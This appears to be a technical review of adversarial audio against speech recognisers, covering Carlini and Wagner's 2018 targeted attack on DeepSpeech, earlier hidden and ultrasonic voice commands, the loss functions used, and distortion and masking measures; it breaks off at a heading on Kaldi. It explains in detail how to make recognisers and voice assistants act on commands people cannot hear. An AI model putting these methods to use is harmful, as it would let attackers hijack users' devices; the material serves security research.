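# Adversarial audio against speech recognition: from the targeted attacks of 2018 to models that follow spoken instructions

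## How a speech recogniser works and what an attack on it means

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation software, live captions and meeting-notes services all depend on it. Adversarial audio is sound that someone has altered to make a speech recogniser transcribe words a listener does not hear, or to make a system behind the recogniser act on them. Researchers had attacked recognisers before 2018, but most later work builds on *Audio Adversarial Examples*, published in January of that year. In it, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made nearly inaudible changes to recordings and got a recogniser to transcribe them as any phrase they chose. They fed the altered files directly into one model whose inner workings they knew. Their experiment left open whether such an attack still works through a loudspeaker and a microphone, whether a single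 added sound can change the transcription of any speech, whether an attack on one model also works on another, and which defences are effective.

### From sound to text

A speech recogniser receives a recording as a list of numbers called samples. There are usually 16,000 samples a second, each a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Five seconds of speech is therefore 80,000 numbers, and an attacker who controls the file can slightly change every one of them.

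Many recognisers work on frequency measurements computed from the audio samples. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, describes the usual steps. Software picks out the stretches that contain speech, filters out high frequencies and cuts the rest into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of each frequency in each frame. The mel scale groups the frequencies roughly as human hearing does, with finer groups for low frequencies than for high ones, and a logarithm compresses the loudness.

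Engineers designed these steps by hand, and training does not change them. Abdullah and colleagues see this as a weakness that image classifiers mostly lack. An attacker can distort a spoken command until people hear it as noise, while the model still recognises the command from the extracted features. Such signal-processing attacks require little knowledge of the model that receives the features.

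According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's recogniser Whisper computes 80 mel channels for each 25-millisecond window of audio, with a new window every 10 milliseconds. Whisper works on 30-second segments, so 480,000 samples become 3,000 frames of 80 numbers. Later versions use 128 channels, according to *DiCoW* (2025), and were trained on up to 5 million hours of audio, compared with 680,000 hours for the original.

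A neural network then turns the frames into probabilities for characters or tokens (words or pieces of words), and a decoding step turns the probabilities into text. Designs differ in how they combine these two steps.

### Four designs

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, divides audio into 50 frames a second. For each frame, it gives a probability to each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a blank, ε. The training transcripts give the words but not when each letter occurs, so DeepSpeech is trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). CTC accepts every frame-by-frame string of symbols, called an alignment, that reduces to the right text after merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. For example, "a a b ε ε b" reduces to "abb"; without the blanks, the two b's would merge. The probability of an alignment is the product of the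 probabilities of its symbols, and the probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all alignments that reduce to it.

Finding the most probable phrase exactly would take far too long, so recognisers approximate. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and reduces the result, which is quick but can miss the most probable phrase. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" 0.4. Greedy decoding picks two blanks, an alignment with probability 0.36, and returns no text. But three alignments ("a a", "a ε" and "ε a") reduce to "a", and together they have probability 0.64. Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidates from frame to frame and returns the best one at the end. It would find the "a" here, but it isn't guaranteed to find the most probable phrase in general.

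A CTC model's output for each frame depends on the recording but not on the letters it produces for other frames. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a strength, because the model can process all frames in parallel, and a weakness, because it has no built-in language model to estimate which words tend to follow which. Engineers often add one during beam search. The outputs are less independent than this suggests, because modern encoders mix information across frames before the model produces any letters, as *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) points out.

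Whisper has an encoder-decoder design. The encoder turns the 3,000 frames into 1,500 vectors, and the decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, write the probability of the next token as

$$P(y_m \mid x, y_{<m})$$

where $x$ is the whole recording and $y_{<m}$ stands for the tokens already written. With greedy decoding the likeliest token becomes part of the transcript and part of the context for the next step. The decoder is thus a language model as well as a recogniser. This helps with unclear speech, and it also means that one wrong token early on can drag later ones with it.

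Whisper uses special tokens, which represent no sound, to mark the start of the transcript, identify the language, set the task (transcription or translation into English) and end the output. An attacker can target these tokens as well as words. A CTC model has no token that ends the output or switches the task. Tabrej and colleagues also describe the recurrent neural network transducer, which joins a frame-by-frame encoder to a small internal language model and is common in live transcription.

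A recogniser only produces text. To answer a question or carry out a request, developers often pass the transcript to a large language model, an arrangement called a cascade. According to *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), its two main drawbacks are that recognition errors carry over into the language model's work and that every stage adds delay. The transcript also omits whatever is not a word. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, give the example of sarcasm, which often lies in the tone. One security advantage of the cascade is that everything reaches the language model as text, which a person or a filter can read first.

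Audio-language models process sound directly and need no transcript at any point. In the scheme Arora and colleagues describe, a speech encoder turns the waveform into vectors, an adapter converts these into the form of the language model's word vectors, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the written prompt. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares a matched pair of systems, one in which Whisper large-v3 transcribes the speech for the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one in which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B receives the speech directly. Audio-language models can also do plain transcription, and *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) treats them as a third family of recogniser beside CTC and encoder-decoder systems.

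In practice, some audio-language models behave much like cascades. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) paired Whisper with the language model inside each of three audio-language models, then compared each cascade's answers with those of the audio-language model, item by item. Ultravox agreed almost completely with its cascade when sorting news stories by topic (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). When both got a story wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found the literal transcript emerging in the language model's intermediate layers. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with a kappa of only 0.54 on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. A false transcript might therefore do much the same damage inside some audio-language models as in a cascade, but this is an extrapolation, since Billa tested ordinary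 speech and background babble, not adversarial audio.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a model's output changes but a person notices no important difference. For audio the usual form is $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the carrier, an ordinary recording of speech, music or noise, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the signal the attacker adds. The attacker keeps $\delta$ quiet by limiting its size, often by capping the largest change to any one sample. Some attackers leave the speech unchanged and put a short sound, called an adversarial prefix, in front of it.

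An untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser produces any wrong transcript, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the one the attacker chose. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recording of the word "lock". Any other transcript satisfies an untargeted attacker, but a targeted one may need "open", which is probably harder to get than "clock" because "clock" sounds like "lock". An untargeted attack that causes enough errors can keep a recording out of a search index or ruin somebody's captions. Carlini and Wagner therefore seem too quick to find untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting. They argue that a misspelled word in a transcript does an attacker little good.

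A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each audio sample to bring the output closer to the goal. A black-box attacker does not have the parameters. Abdullah and colleagues use narrower categories. Their white-box attacker also knows the filtering, the features and the decoder, their grey-box attacker knows some of these, and their black-box attacker knows only the task, for instance that the system transcribes English. They add a "no-box" attacker who lacks even that, such as a caller whose phone call goes through a surveillance system she has never seen. Some attackers without the parameters see the system's output probabilities, while others see only the final transcript. Every query may cost money or raise suspicion.

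*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, claims about a defence are either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The US standards institute, NIST, uses much the same categories in its official vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

Carlini and Wagner assume that the attacker wants an exact phrase transcribed, knows the model completely, and feeds the altered file directly into it, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. Someone in a café who plays a sound near a stranger's phone may know nothing about the recogniser, cannot alter the stranger's speech, and has to get the sound through the air, past other noise and into an unfamiliar microphone. Telephone lines and mp3 compression also damage a perturbation before it reaches the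 recogniser. We can therefore infer very little about an attack's success in the café from its success rate under Carlini and Wagner's assumptions.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER), the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn what the speaker said into the transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the recogniser writes "turn on the lights", one substitution ("on" for "off") and one deletion ("kitchen") over five words give a WER of 40%. An empty transcript has five deletions and scores 100%. A transcript of eight words, all wrong, has five substitutions and three insertions and scores 160%. Some papers write the rate as a decimal, so the WER of 1.18 that Liu and colleagues report for one of their attacks means 118%.

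WER gives every word the same weight. If a recogniser transcribes "turn off the kitchen lights" as "turn on the kitchen lights", the WER is only 20%, but the command is reversed. WER can also be high for a good transcript. Radford and colleagues found that differences of style, such as a space inside a contraction, inflated the error rate, and that standardising the text reduced WER by up to half on several datasets.

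For untargeted attacks, researchers usually report how far WER rises. This figure is nearly useless for targeted attacks, because a high WER shows that the transcript is wrong, not that it is what the attacker wanted. Carlini and Wagner count a targeted attack as a success only if the output matches the target phrase character for character. Looser rules exist, and success rates measured under different rules can't be compared.

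### Why a chosen sentence looked out of reach

By 2017 researchers could make image classifiers output a label of their choice, but speech recognisers seemed harder to attack this way. An image classifier scores every label in a fixed list, so an attacker can raise the score of one label until it is the highest. A speech recogniser has no fixed list of transcripts to score. With 28 possible symbols in each of 50 frames, one second of audio has $28^{50}$ possible alignments, or about $10^{72}$. Many of these reduce to the same text, but there are still too many distinct texts to enumerate.

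Timing also makes the attack harder. Each letter of the target phrase must be the highest-scoring output at some point in the recording, in the right order and with no stray letters in between. DeepSpeech is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from frame to frame. A change at one moment therefore also disturbs later output, so the attacker has to tune the whole recording together. Abdullah and colleagues add that gradients through a long sequence can vanish or explode, and that beam search provides no gradient.

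*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) addresses a related problem. WER counts whole words, so it usually stays the same when the audio changes slightly, and when it does change, it jumps. This leaves no slope for a gradient-based optimiser to follow. *Houdini* therefore multiplies the error by a smooth term that depends on the gap between the model's score for the reference text and its score for the text it produced.

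This method worked well when the attacker needed only to cause errors. With the smallest perturbation tested, the word error rate was 2.3 times that of an attack using the ordinary CTC training loss. The method worked less well for targeted attacks. Starting from a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", Cisse and colleagues aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded nothing like the speech, the transcript was wrong but not close to the target. They concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" on speech than on vision systems. Other groups had already got recognisers to accept commands that people could not understand, but they did so by synthesising new sounds rather than altering existing recordings.

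The number of possible transcriptions is a weaker obstacle than it appears, because an attacker who has already chosen the target sentence does not need to search the others. The attacker needs only the probability of that sentence, summed over its alignments, and the gradient to increase it. CTC training efficiently computes this probability for every sentence in the training data, and Carlini and Wagner built their attack on it.

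## Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack of 2018

Several earlier attacks worked when played through a loudspeaker, which Carlini and Wagner's did not. But those earlier attacks relied on sounds built from scratch or on a flaw in the microphone, and none could make a speech recognizer transcribe an ordinary recording as an unrelated sentence.

### Attacks before 2018

The oldest of these attacks dates from 2015. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues reduced a spoken command to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs, a compressed form of the mel measurements that many recognisers use) and rebuilt a sound from those numbers alone. The rebuilt sound keeps what the recogniser uses but loses much of what people rely on. The researchers tuned four settings by hand, including frame length and the number of frequency bands, until listeners found the command hard to follow but Google's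 assistant still accepted it. (The title is a phrase that the assistant often mistook for "OK Google".) Every command they selected worked on a phone with speakers about 30 cm away. More than 95% of paid listeners transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly, while the median transcription of the mangled version missed the phrase completely.

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, repeated this attack with background noise and got more modest results. Phones recognised 60% of the mangled commands and 85% of the normal ones, while listeners understood 41% of the mangled commands and 81% of the normal ones. The mangled "call 911" failed as a hidden command because 94% of listeners understood it. The researchers had judged it unintelligible, but they already knew what it was meant to be.

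They then built a much stronger attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose parameters they had. Sphinx is an older type of recogniser that uses a statistical model without a neural network to match each frame of audio to a phoneme, a basic speech sound. The attackers wrote the command as a list of phonemes and searched, one frame at a time, for any audio that Sphinx would match to that list. They also gave each phoneme as few frames as possible, about four where a human speaker might take a dozen, because a phoneme's duration barely affects Sphinx's recognition but is noticeable to people.

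The resulting files worked when the researchers fed them directly into Sphinx but failed over a loudspeaker. So they included the loudspeaker in the search. They played each candidate frame, recorded it, measured how far the recording was from the target, corrected for the difference and tried again, 50 times per frame. One command, "okay google, take a picture", took 32 hours. Sphinx then recognised it in 82 of 100 playings from half a metre away. Listeners made 377 attempts to write down commands made this way, and only one captured the meaning. In a second test, the researchers placed such a sound between two normal spoken phrases. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most apparently did not take it for speech.

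Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made commands that people could not hear. They shifted a spoken command $m(t)$ up to an ultrasonic frequency $f_c$, above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing, by playing

$$s(t) = \big(1 + m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

An ideal microphone would pass this signal on unchanged, and a filter behind it would remove everything above 20 kHz. But real microphones are slightly nonlinear. Their output is roughly $A\,s + B\,s^2$, and squaring the signal above produces, among other terms, $B\,m(t)$, which is the original command at its original pitch. The filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves the command. In a bench test, Zhang and colleagues put a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier and found the 2 kHz tone in the output of both types of microphone they tried. They validated the attack on seven recognition systems across 16 device models. For example,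 they used it to start a FaceTime call on an iPhone and to manipulate an Audi's navigation system. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports a similar attack that succeeded every time against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

DolphinAttack exploits a flaw in the microphone. By the time the signal reaches the recogniser, it is a real spoken command, and the recogniser transcribes it correctly, so we learn little from it about speech recognisers. The noise-like commands do exploit the recogniser, but the attacker has to play a strange sound, which a phone's owner may wonder about. An adversarial example, in the sense used since then, is hidden in a recording that sounds ordinary.

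*Houdini* came closest to this for whole sentences, but it only worked when the target phrase sounded like the original. Even then, the resulting transcription could be far from the target. Starting from "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness", Cisse and colleagues aimed for "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness" and got "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser".

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018), published in the same month as Carlini and Wagner's paper, described a targeted attack that left ordinary recordings sounding ordinary. It targeted a much simpler model, which sorts one-second clips into single words such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go". The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with many copies of a clip, each with slight random noise, and scores every copy by the probability the model gives to the target word. High-scoring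 copies are more likely to become parents of the next generation, which mixes their noise and adds a little more. The attacker needs the model's probabilities but not its parameters. The attack succeeded within 500 generations in 87% of 4,500 trials, with a median time of 37 seconds.

With its fixed list of words, this model was as open to attack as an image classifier. Alzantot and colleagues left open whether anyone could do the same with sentences. They also argued that gradient-based attacks did not directly apply to speech, because nobody could efficiently compute a gradient through the MFCC step. But *Hidden Voice Commands* had already used such a gradient in 2016, one frame at a time, and Carlini and Wagner computed it for a whole recording at once.

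### The loss that the attacker lowers

Carlini and Wagner begin with the quantity that DeepSpeech's own training minimises. For a recording $x$, let $f(x)$ be the table of symbol probabilities that the network produces, one row per frame. The CTC loss of a phrase $p$ is

$$\text{CTC-Loss}(f(x), p) = -\log \Pr(p \mid f(x))$$

The probability on the right is the sum over all alignments that reduce to $p$. The loss is zero when the phrase is certain and grows as the phrase becomes less likely. Engineers train the network by adjusting it to lower the loss of the correct transcript for fixed audio, whereas the attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the audio to lower the loss of a false transcript.

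A recording of two frames is enough to see how this works. Suppose the only symbols are "a", "b" and the blank, and the network gives these probabilities:

| | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The recogniser transcribes the audio as "a", but the attacker wants "b". Three alignments reduce to "a": "a a" (0.15), "a ε" (0.30) and "ε a" (0.09). Their probabilities add up to 0.54, which gives a loss of about 0.62 using natural logarithms. Three alignments reduce to "b": "b b" (0.02), "b ε" (0.12) and "ε b" (0.03). These add up to 0.17, a loss of about 1.77. The remaining probability is split among the empty transcript (0.18), "ba" (0.06) and "ab" (0.05).

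With subscripts for the frames, the probability of "b" is $b_1 b_2 + b_1 \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1 b_2$. Raising $b_1$ by 0.01 adds 0.007 to this probability, while raising $b_2$ by the same amount adds only 0.005, so changing the first frame is more effective. The gradient gives these rates of change for every symbol in every frame at once. The attacker cannot set the probabilities directly, so they use the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the network and the mel features to the individual audio samples. This shows whether to raise or lower each of the 16,000 samples in every second of sound.

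Suppose the attacker changes the audio so that the first frame's probabilities are 0.2 for "a", 0.5 for "b" and 0.3 for the blank, and leaves the second frame as before. Now "b" has a probability of 0.38 and "a" only 0.27, so the recogniser outputs "b" even though the attacker altered only one of the two frames. The loss of "b" has fallen to 0.97, which is still well above zero. The later refinement of the attack depends on the fact that an attack can succeed before the loss reaches zero.

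For a real recording, CTC software goes through the frames in order and keeps a running total for each position in the phrase. Each total is the combined probability of every partial alignment that has reached that position. This avoids listing every alignment, and the amount of computation grows with the number of frames multiplied by the length of the phrase. Carlini and Wagner refer readers to Hannun's visual guide, *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017), for a fuller account of CTC.

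Cisse and colleagues had already used the same calculation of the target's probability in *Houdini* to score phrases, so it does not explain why Carlini and Wagner's attack reached arbitrary sentences and *Houdini* did not. Carlini and Wagner credit their iterative optimisation, adapted from their earlier work on images. This is plausible, but neither paper contains a direct comparison that would settle it.

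### Searching for a quiet perturbation

The attacker wants the quietest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the recogniser output the target phrase $t$. Carlini and Wagner measure loudness by the largest sample in a signal, on the decibel scale:

$$\text{dB}(x) = \max_i\ 20\log_{10}(x_i), \qquad \text{dB}_x(\delta) = \text{dB}(\delta) - \text{dB}(x)$$

The second quantity, the distortion, compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the carrier. It is negative when the perturbation is quieter, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten. At −20 dB, the largest change to any sample is a tenth of the carrier's largest sample. A signal-to-noise ratio instead compares energy over the whole recording.

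The direct formulation is to minimise $\text{dB}_x(\delta)$ subject to $C(x+\delta) = t$, where $C$ stands for the recogniser's final transcript. Gradient descent can't do much with that condition, because the transcript either matches or it doesn't, and a near miss doesn't show which way to change $\delta$. So Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a penalty, the CTC loss $\ell$ of the target phrase, multiplied by a constant $c$ that sets the weight of the transcript relative to the loudness.

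A second difficulty comes from the loudness measure itself. Only the single largest sample counts, so an optimiser that pushes that sample down may let others rise, and it tends to oscillate without settling. They therefore minimise the energy of the perturbation, the sum of its squared samples, and use the peak only as a cap:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

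The search starts with a high cap $\tau$ on the perturbation. Each time it finds a perturbation that produces the target phrase, it lowers the cap and continues from that perturbation. When it can no longer find one under the cap, it returns the last one that worked. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps of gradient descent for each attack on speech. Every step adjusts the whole recording, whereas the attack on Sphinx finished one frame before starting the next.

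### Ignoring the letters already won

The CTC loss is convenient, but it makes the attacker add more sound than necessary. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". The attacker only needs to turn the X into a D. But the CTC loss keeps falling as the A becomes more like an A, so the optimiser uses part of its perturbation on letters that are already right. In the two-frame case above, the loss of "b" was still 0.97 after the attack had succeeded, and the optimiser would have continued to minimise it.

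Their second loss looks at one frame at a time and gives no credit beyond a win. Let $\pi_i$ be the symbol the attacker wants in frame $i$, and $f(x')^i_s$ the network's score for symbol $s$ there. The loss for the frame is

$$\ell_i = \max\left(\max_{s \ne \pi_i} f(x')^i_s - f(x')^i_{\pi_i},\ 0\right)$$

This is the lead of the strongest rival over the wanted symbol. Once the wanted symbol is ahead, the loss is zero and the optimiser can spend its effort on making the perturbation quieter. (Carlini and Wagner print the two terms in the opposite order, but their explanation fits this version.)

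To use this loss, the attacker must specify which symbol belongs in each frame, and trying every possible alignment would take too long. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the attack twice. The first run uses the CTC loss to find audio that is transcribed as the target phrase. They take the most likely symbol in each frame of that audio as the alignment. The second run starts from the first run's perturbation, keeps the alignment fixed and minimises the perturbation's energy plus the frame losses.

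They also replace the single constant $c$ with a separate $c_i$ for each frame, because some letters are harder to produce than others. A single constant has to be large enough for the hardest letter, which gives all the others more weight than they need.

The mean distortion fell from −31 dB to −38 dB, which more than halves the peak of the perturbation, but the quieter audio works reliably only against greedy decoding. To see why, suppose that in the two-frame example the second run reduces the perturbation until the first frame's probabilities are 0.34 for "b", 0.33 for "a" and 0.33 for the blank. The most likely symbols are still "b" in the first frame and the blank in the second, so every frame loss is zero and greedy decoding outputs "b". But the alignments of "a" now add up to 0.40 and those of "b" to only 0.27, so a decoder that sums over alignments would output "a", the original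 transcript.

Beam search approximates this sum. When Carlini and Wagner decoded the quieter audio with beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but did not match the target exactly. The −38 dB figure therefore applies to an easier task, fooling a simpler decoder, which accounts for part of the 7 dB improvement.

### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech from volunteers. For each, they chose 10 wrong transcripts at random, leaving out any that could not fit into the recording's frames. In all 1,000 attacks, DeepSpeech's output matched the chosen transcript exactly. They also published their code, the 100 recordings and a set of altered samples, so anyone with the same version of DeepSpeech could check the result.

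The 100% success rate is less informative than the distortion. The search starts with a limit on the perturbation's loudness that is high enough to find some solution, then lowers it, so a difficult pair of recording and target produces a louder perturbation, not a failure. Distortion varied a lot, with a 95% interval of −15 dB to −45 dB. At −15 dB the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth of the original recording's, and at −45 dB it is less than 1/170. Carlini and Wagner compare the mean, −31 dB, to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking.

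They tried the attack under several other conditions. The last column of the table converts decibels into a ratio of peaks.

| Attack | Distortion | Perturbation's peak relative to the carrier's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB (mean) | about 1/35 |
| Speech to a chosen phrase, frame-by-frame loss, greedy decoding | −38 dB (mean) | about 1/80 |
| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB (mean) | 1/10 |
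| Chosen text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB (mean) | about 1/8 |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | less than 1/170 |

Carlini and Wagner also used music as the carrier, taking five-second clips of classical pieces and target phrases from Common Voice. They used the same method but allowed 20,000 steps, and the perturbation had to be considerably louder than for speech. An attacker who uses music doesn't need a recording of anyone speaking, and a listener has no reason to suspect that the sound contains words.

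DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or 50 a second. Someone speaking English at 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters a second. Carlini and Wagner reached the full 50, so a short clip can contain a long hidden text. At this rate only one alignment exists, with one character in each frame, so they could use the frame-by-frame loss from the start. The text can't have double letters at the full rate, because DeepSpeech merges repeated characters unless a blank separates them.

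The easiest goal was to make the recogniser transcribe nothing. Either a blank or a space has to outrank every letter in each frame, and the optimiser can use whichever needs less distortion at that point. This worked for any phrase with distortion below −45 dB. At least for this model, hiding speech therefore takes much less distortion than replacing it with other words.

Carlini and Wagner use the result on silence to explain why longer original recordings were easier to attack than shorter ones. A longer recording contains more speech sounds, so the attacker can silence the ones that aren't needed and keep a sequence that already nearly matches the target. In a short recording, the attacker has to create sounds that were never there. Longer target phrases were harder to produce, with each extra character requiring about 0.1 dB more distortion. The two effects seemed roughly to cancel out,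 though Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical significance.

### Why a single step failed

For images, a much cheaper attack often works. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the loss:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, t)\big)$$

This works if the model is close to linear near the original input, because the direction that helps at the start then keeps helping further along. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which introduced the method, argued that this near-linearity is the main reason adversarial examples exist. The alternative view was that they are isolated blind spots in the network.

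Carlini and Wagner could not produce a chosen phrase in audio with the single-step gradient method. To find out why, they took a recording for which their full attack had already found an adversarial example and measured the CTC loss along two straight lines, one in the direction of the gradient step and the other toward the known adversarial example. Along the gradient direction, the loss fell faster at first but levelled off far above what the attack needed to succeed. Toward the adversarial example, it fell more slowly but kept falling until the transcript changed.

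They attribute this to the mel features, which involve a logarithm, and to the recurrent network, which passes its state through many rounds of computation. After even a modest change to the audio, the gradient from the starting point no longer gives the right direction, so the attacker takes thousands of small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

The transcript became correct only once the loss fell below 10. With natural logarithms, a loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A phrase that unlikely can still be the recogniser's most probable output, because the rest of the probability is spread over a vast number of other phrases. The large number of possible transcripts, which had made targeted attacks look hard, therefore helps the attacker here.

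A single step made DeepSpeech get a phrase wrong, although the slower method did so with less distortion. The nonlinearity therefore seems to hinder mainly targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner call their evidence preliminary, and their plot covers only one recording and one network. The evidence shows that the linear explanation is incomplete for at least this recogniser, but not whether speech recognisers in general differ from image classifiers in this respect.

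### What the attack assumes, and what it left open

The attacker needs every parameter of the recogniser and has to deliver the altered file intact. A little random noise or mp3 compression undoes the quietest examples unless the attacker prepares for it with a louder perturbation. The attack is also slow, taking about an hour for one example on a single graphics card of the time, or a few minutes each when Carlini and Wagner prepared ten together. The search tunes the perturbation to one carrier recording, which the attacker must have in advance, so the method could not be used on a live conversation.

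These conditions fit someone who uploads a doctored file to a service running a published model. Carlini and Wagner say their examples pose a limited threat in the real world, and they end with four questions that follow fairly directly from these limits.

Carlini and Wagner's attack did not work over the air. After a loudspeaker had played the file and a microphone had recorded it, the transcript no longer matched the target. They expected later work to succeed, because hidden voice commands and DolphinAttack had both worked over the air, and because researchers working on images had gone from altered files to altered physical objects within a few years. The first reason is weaker than it seems. The hidden voice commands of 2016 could be any sound that Sphinx would accept, played at full volume. A perturbation 31 dB below the carrier has to survive the same echoes and microphone with far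 less energy, while the carrier plays over it.

Carlini and Wagner also ask whether universal perturbations exist for audio. Researchers had found single patterns that make an image classifier wrong about almost any picture. An attacker could play an equivalent sound over whatever someone was saying, without knowing the speech in advance. The image patterns only caused errors, but Carlini and Wagner imagine one sound that makes any speech transcribe as a chosen phrase. A sound that only ruins transcripts might be much easier to find, and an answer to one version of the question might not hold for the other.

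Another question is whether the examples transfer from one model to another, which would let an attacker prepare audio on a model they own and use it against one they have never seen. *Houdini* had reported a few untargeted cases, in which audio made to confuse one recogniser also confused Google's. Carlini and Wagner asked for a single perturbation that gives the same chosen phrase on several models. They thought black-box attacks on speech would probably follow, as they had for images, but they did not test transfer.

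The last question is which defences work for audio. As far as Carlini and Wagner knew, researchers had tested proposed defences only on images. They suggest that audio is a useful check, because a method that really makes neural networks more robust should also help with sound. One that helps only with images may depend on some peculiarity of images.

Their list omits whether people notice the change. Carlini and Wagner call the perturbation nearly inaudible, but they report no listening test. They measure its peak in decibels, concede that this might not be a perfect measure of distortion, and invite readers to listen to the samples.

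## Whether people can hear the change

Carlini and Wagner argue that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible, which is true but leaves open how small it must be. Their figures can also make the change look smaller than it sounds. A mean distortion of −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak is 2.8% of the carrier's. Squaring 2.8% gives about 0.08%, which is probably why their abstract describes the altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original. Their comparison with the background noise of a quiet room is weak evidence that the change is inaudible, since people can hear that noise whenever nobody is talking.

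### Measures of distortion

Carlini and Wagner's peak distortion depends only on the largest sample of each signal, while the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) takes every sample into account:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Other papers only cap the largest change to any one sample, called the max-norm and written $\|\delta\|_\infty$.

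Suppose a carrier has a peak of 10,000 and an average level of 1,000, and the perturbation has a peak of 282 and an average level of 100. (The average here is the root mean square, or RMS, which is the square root of the mean squared sample.) Then

$$20\log_{10}\frac{282}{10{,}000} \approx -31\text{ dB}, \qquad 20\log_{10}\frac{1{,}000}{100} = 20\text{ dB}$$

The same perturbation is 31 dB below the carrier by peak but only 20 dB below it by energy. Speech has a few sharp peaks and many quiet stretches, and this carrier's peak is ten times its average level. The perturbation is steadier, with a peak only 2.8 times its average, which accounts for the 11 dB difference. A steady hiss under speech therefore looks quieter when the two are compared by peak than by energy.

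The max-norm of this perturbation is 282 whatever the carrier, so the perturbation is larger relative to a quiet carrier than to a loud one. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), for example, reports one result with a limit of 100, which is −40 dB relative to a carrier that peaks at 10,000 but −14 dB relative to one that peaks at 500. Alzantot and colleagues changed only the eight lowest bits of each 16-bit sample, which caps the change at 255 and has the same drawback.

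None of these measures shows where in the recording the perturbation falls. If the speaker in the example pauses for half a second, the perturbation plays alone during the pause, but the SNR of the whole recording hardly reflects this. Segmental SNR, which averages the ratio over short stretches, reflects it better. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence for speech recognisers, used segmental SNR as a proxy for perceived quality, but also ran a listening test. Segmental SNR still doesn't account for pitch, which strongly affects whether people hear a sound.

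### How loud sounds hide quiet ones

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 compression uses it to discard parts of a recording that people wouldn't hear. Masking also works over short periods. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's press release *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019), the researcher Lea Schönherr explains that while the ear is processing a sound at one frequency, people miss other quiet sounds for a few milliseconds.

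Even in silence, a sound has to reach a certain level before people hear it, and this threshold depends on frequency. A loud tone at 1 kHz raises the threshold for nearby frequencies and has little effect on distant ones. Speech and music contain many such tones and change constantly, so the threshold varies with both time and frequency.

Suppose the threshold at some moment is 50 dB at 1 kHz and 20 dB at 4 kHz. People can't hear an added sound of 45 dB at 1 kHz, but they can hear one of 30 dB at 4 kHz, even though it has only about a thirtieth of the energy. An attacker who knows the thresholds can therefore add a lot of sound where the carrier is loud and almost none where it is quiet.

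### Hiding commands from listeners to Kaldi's audio

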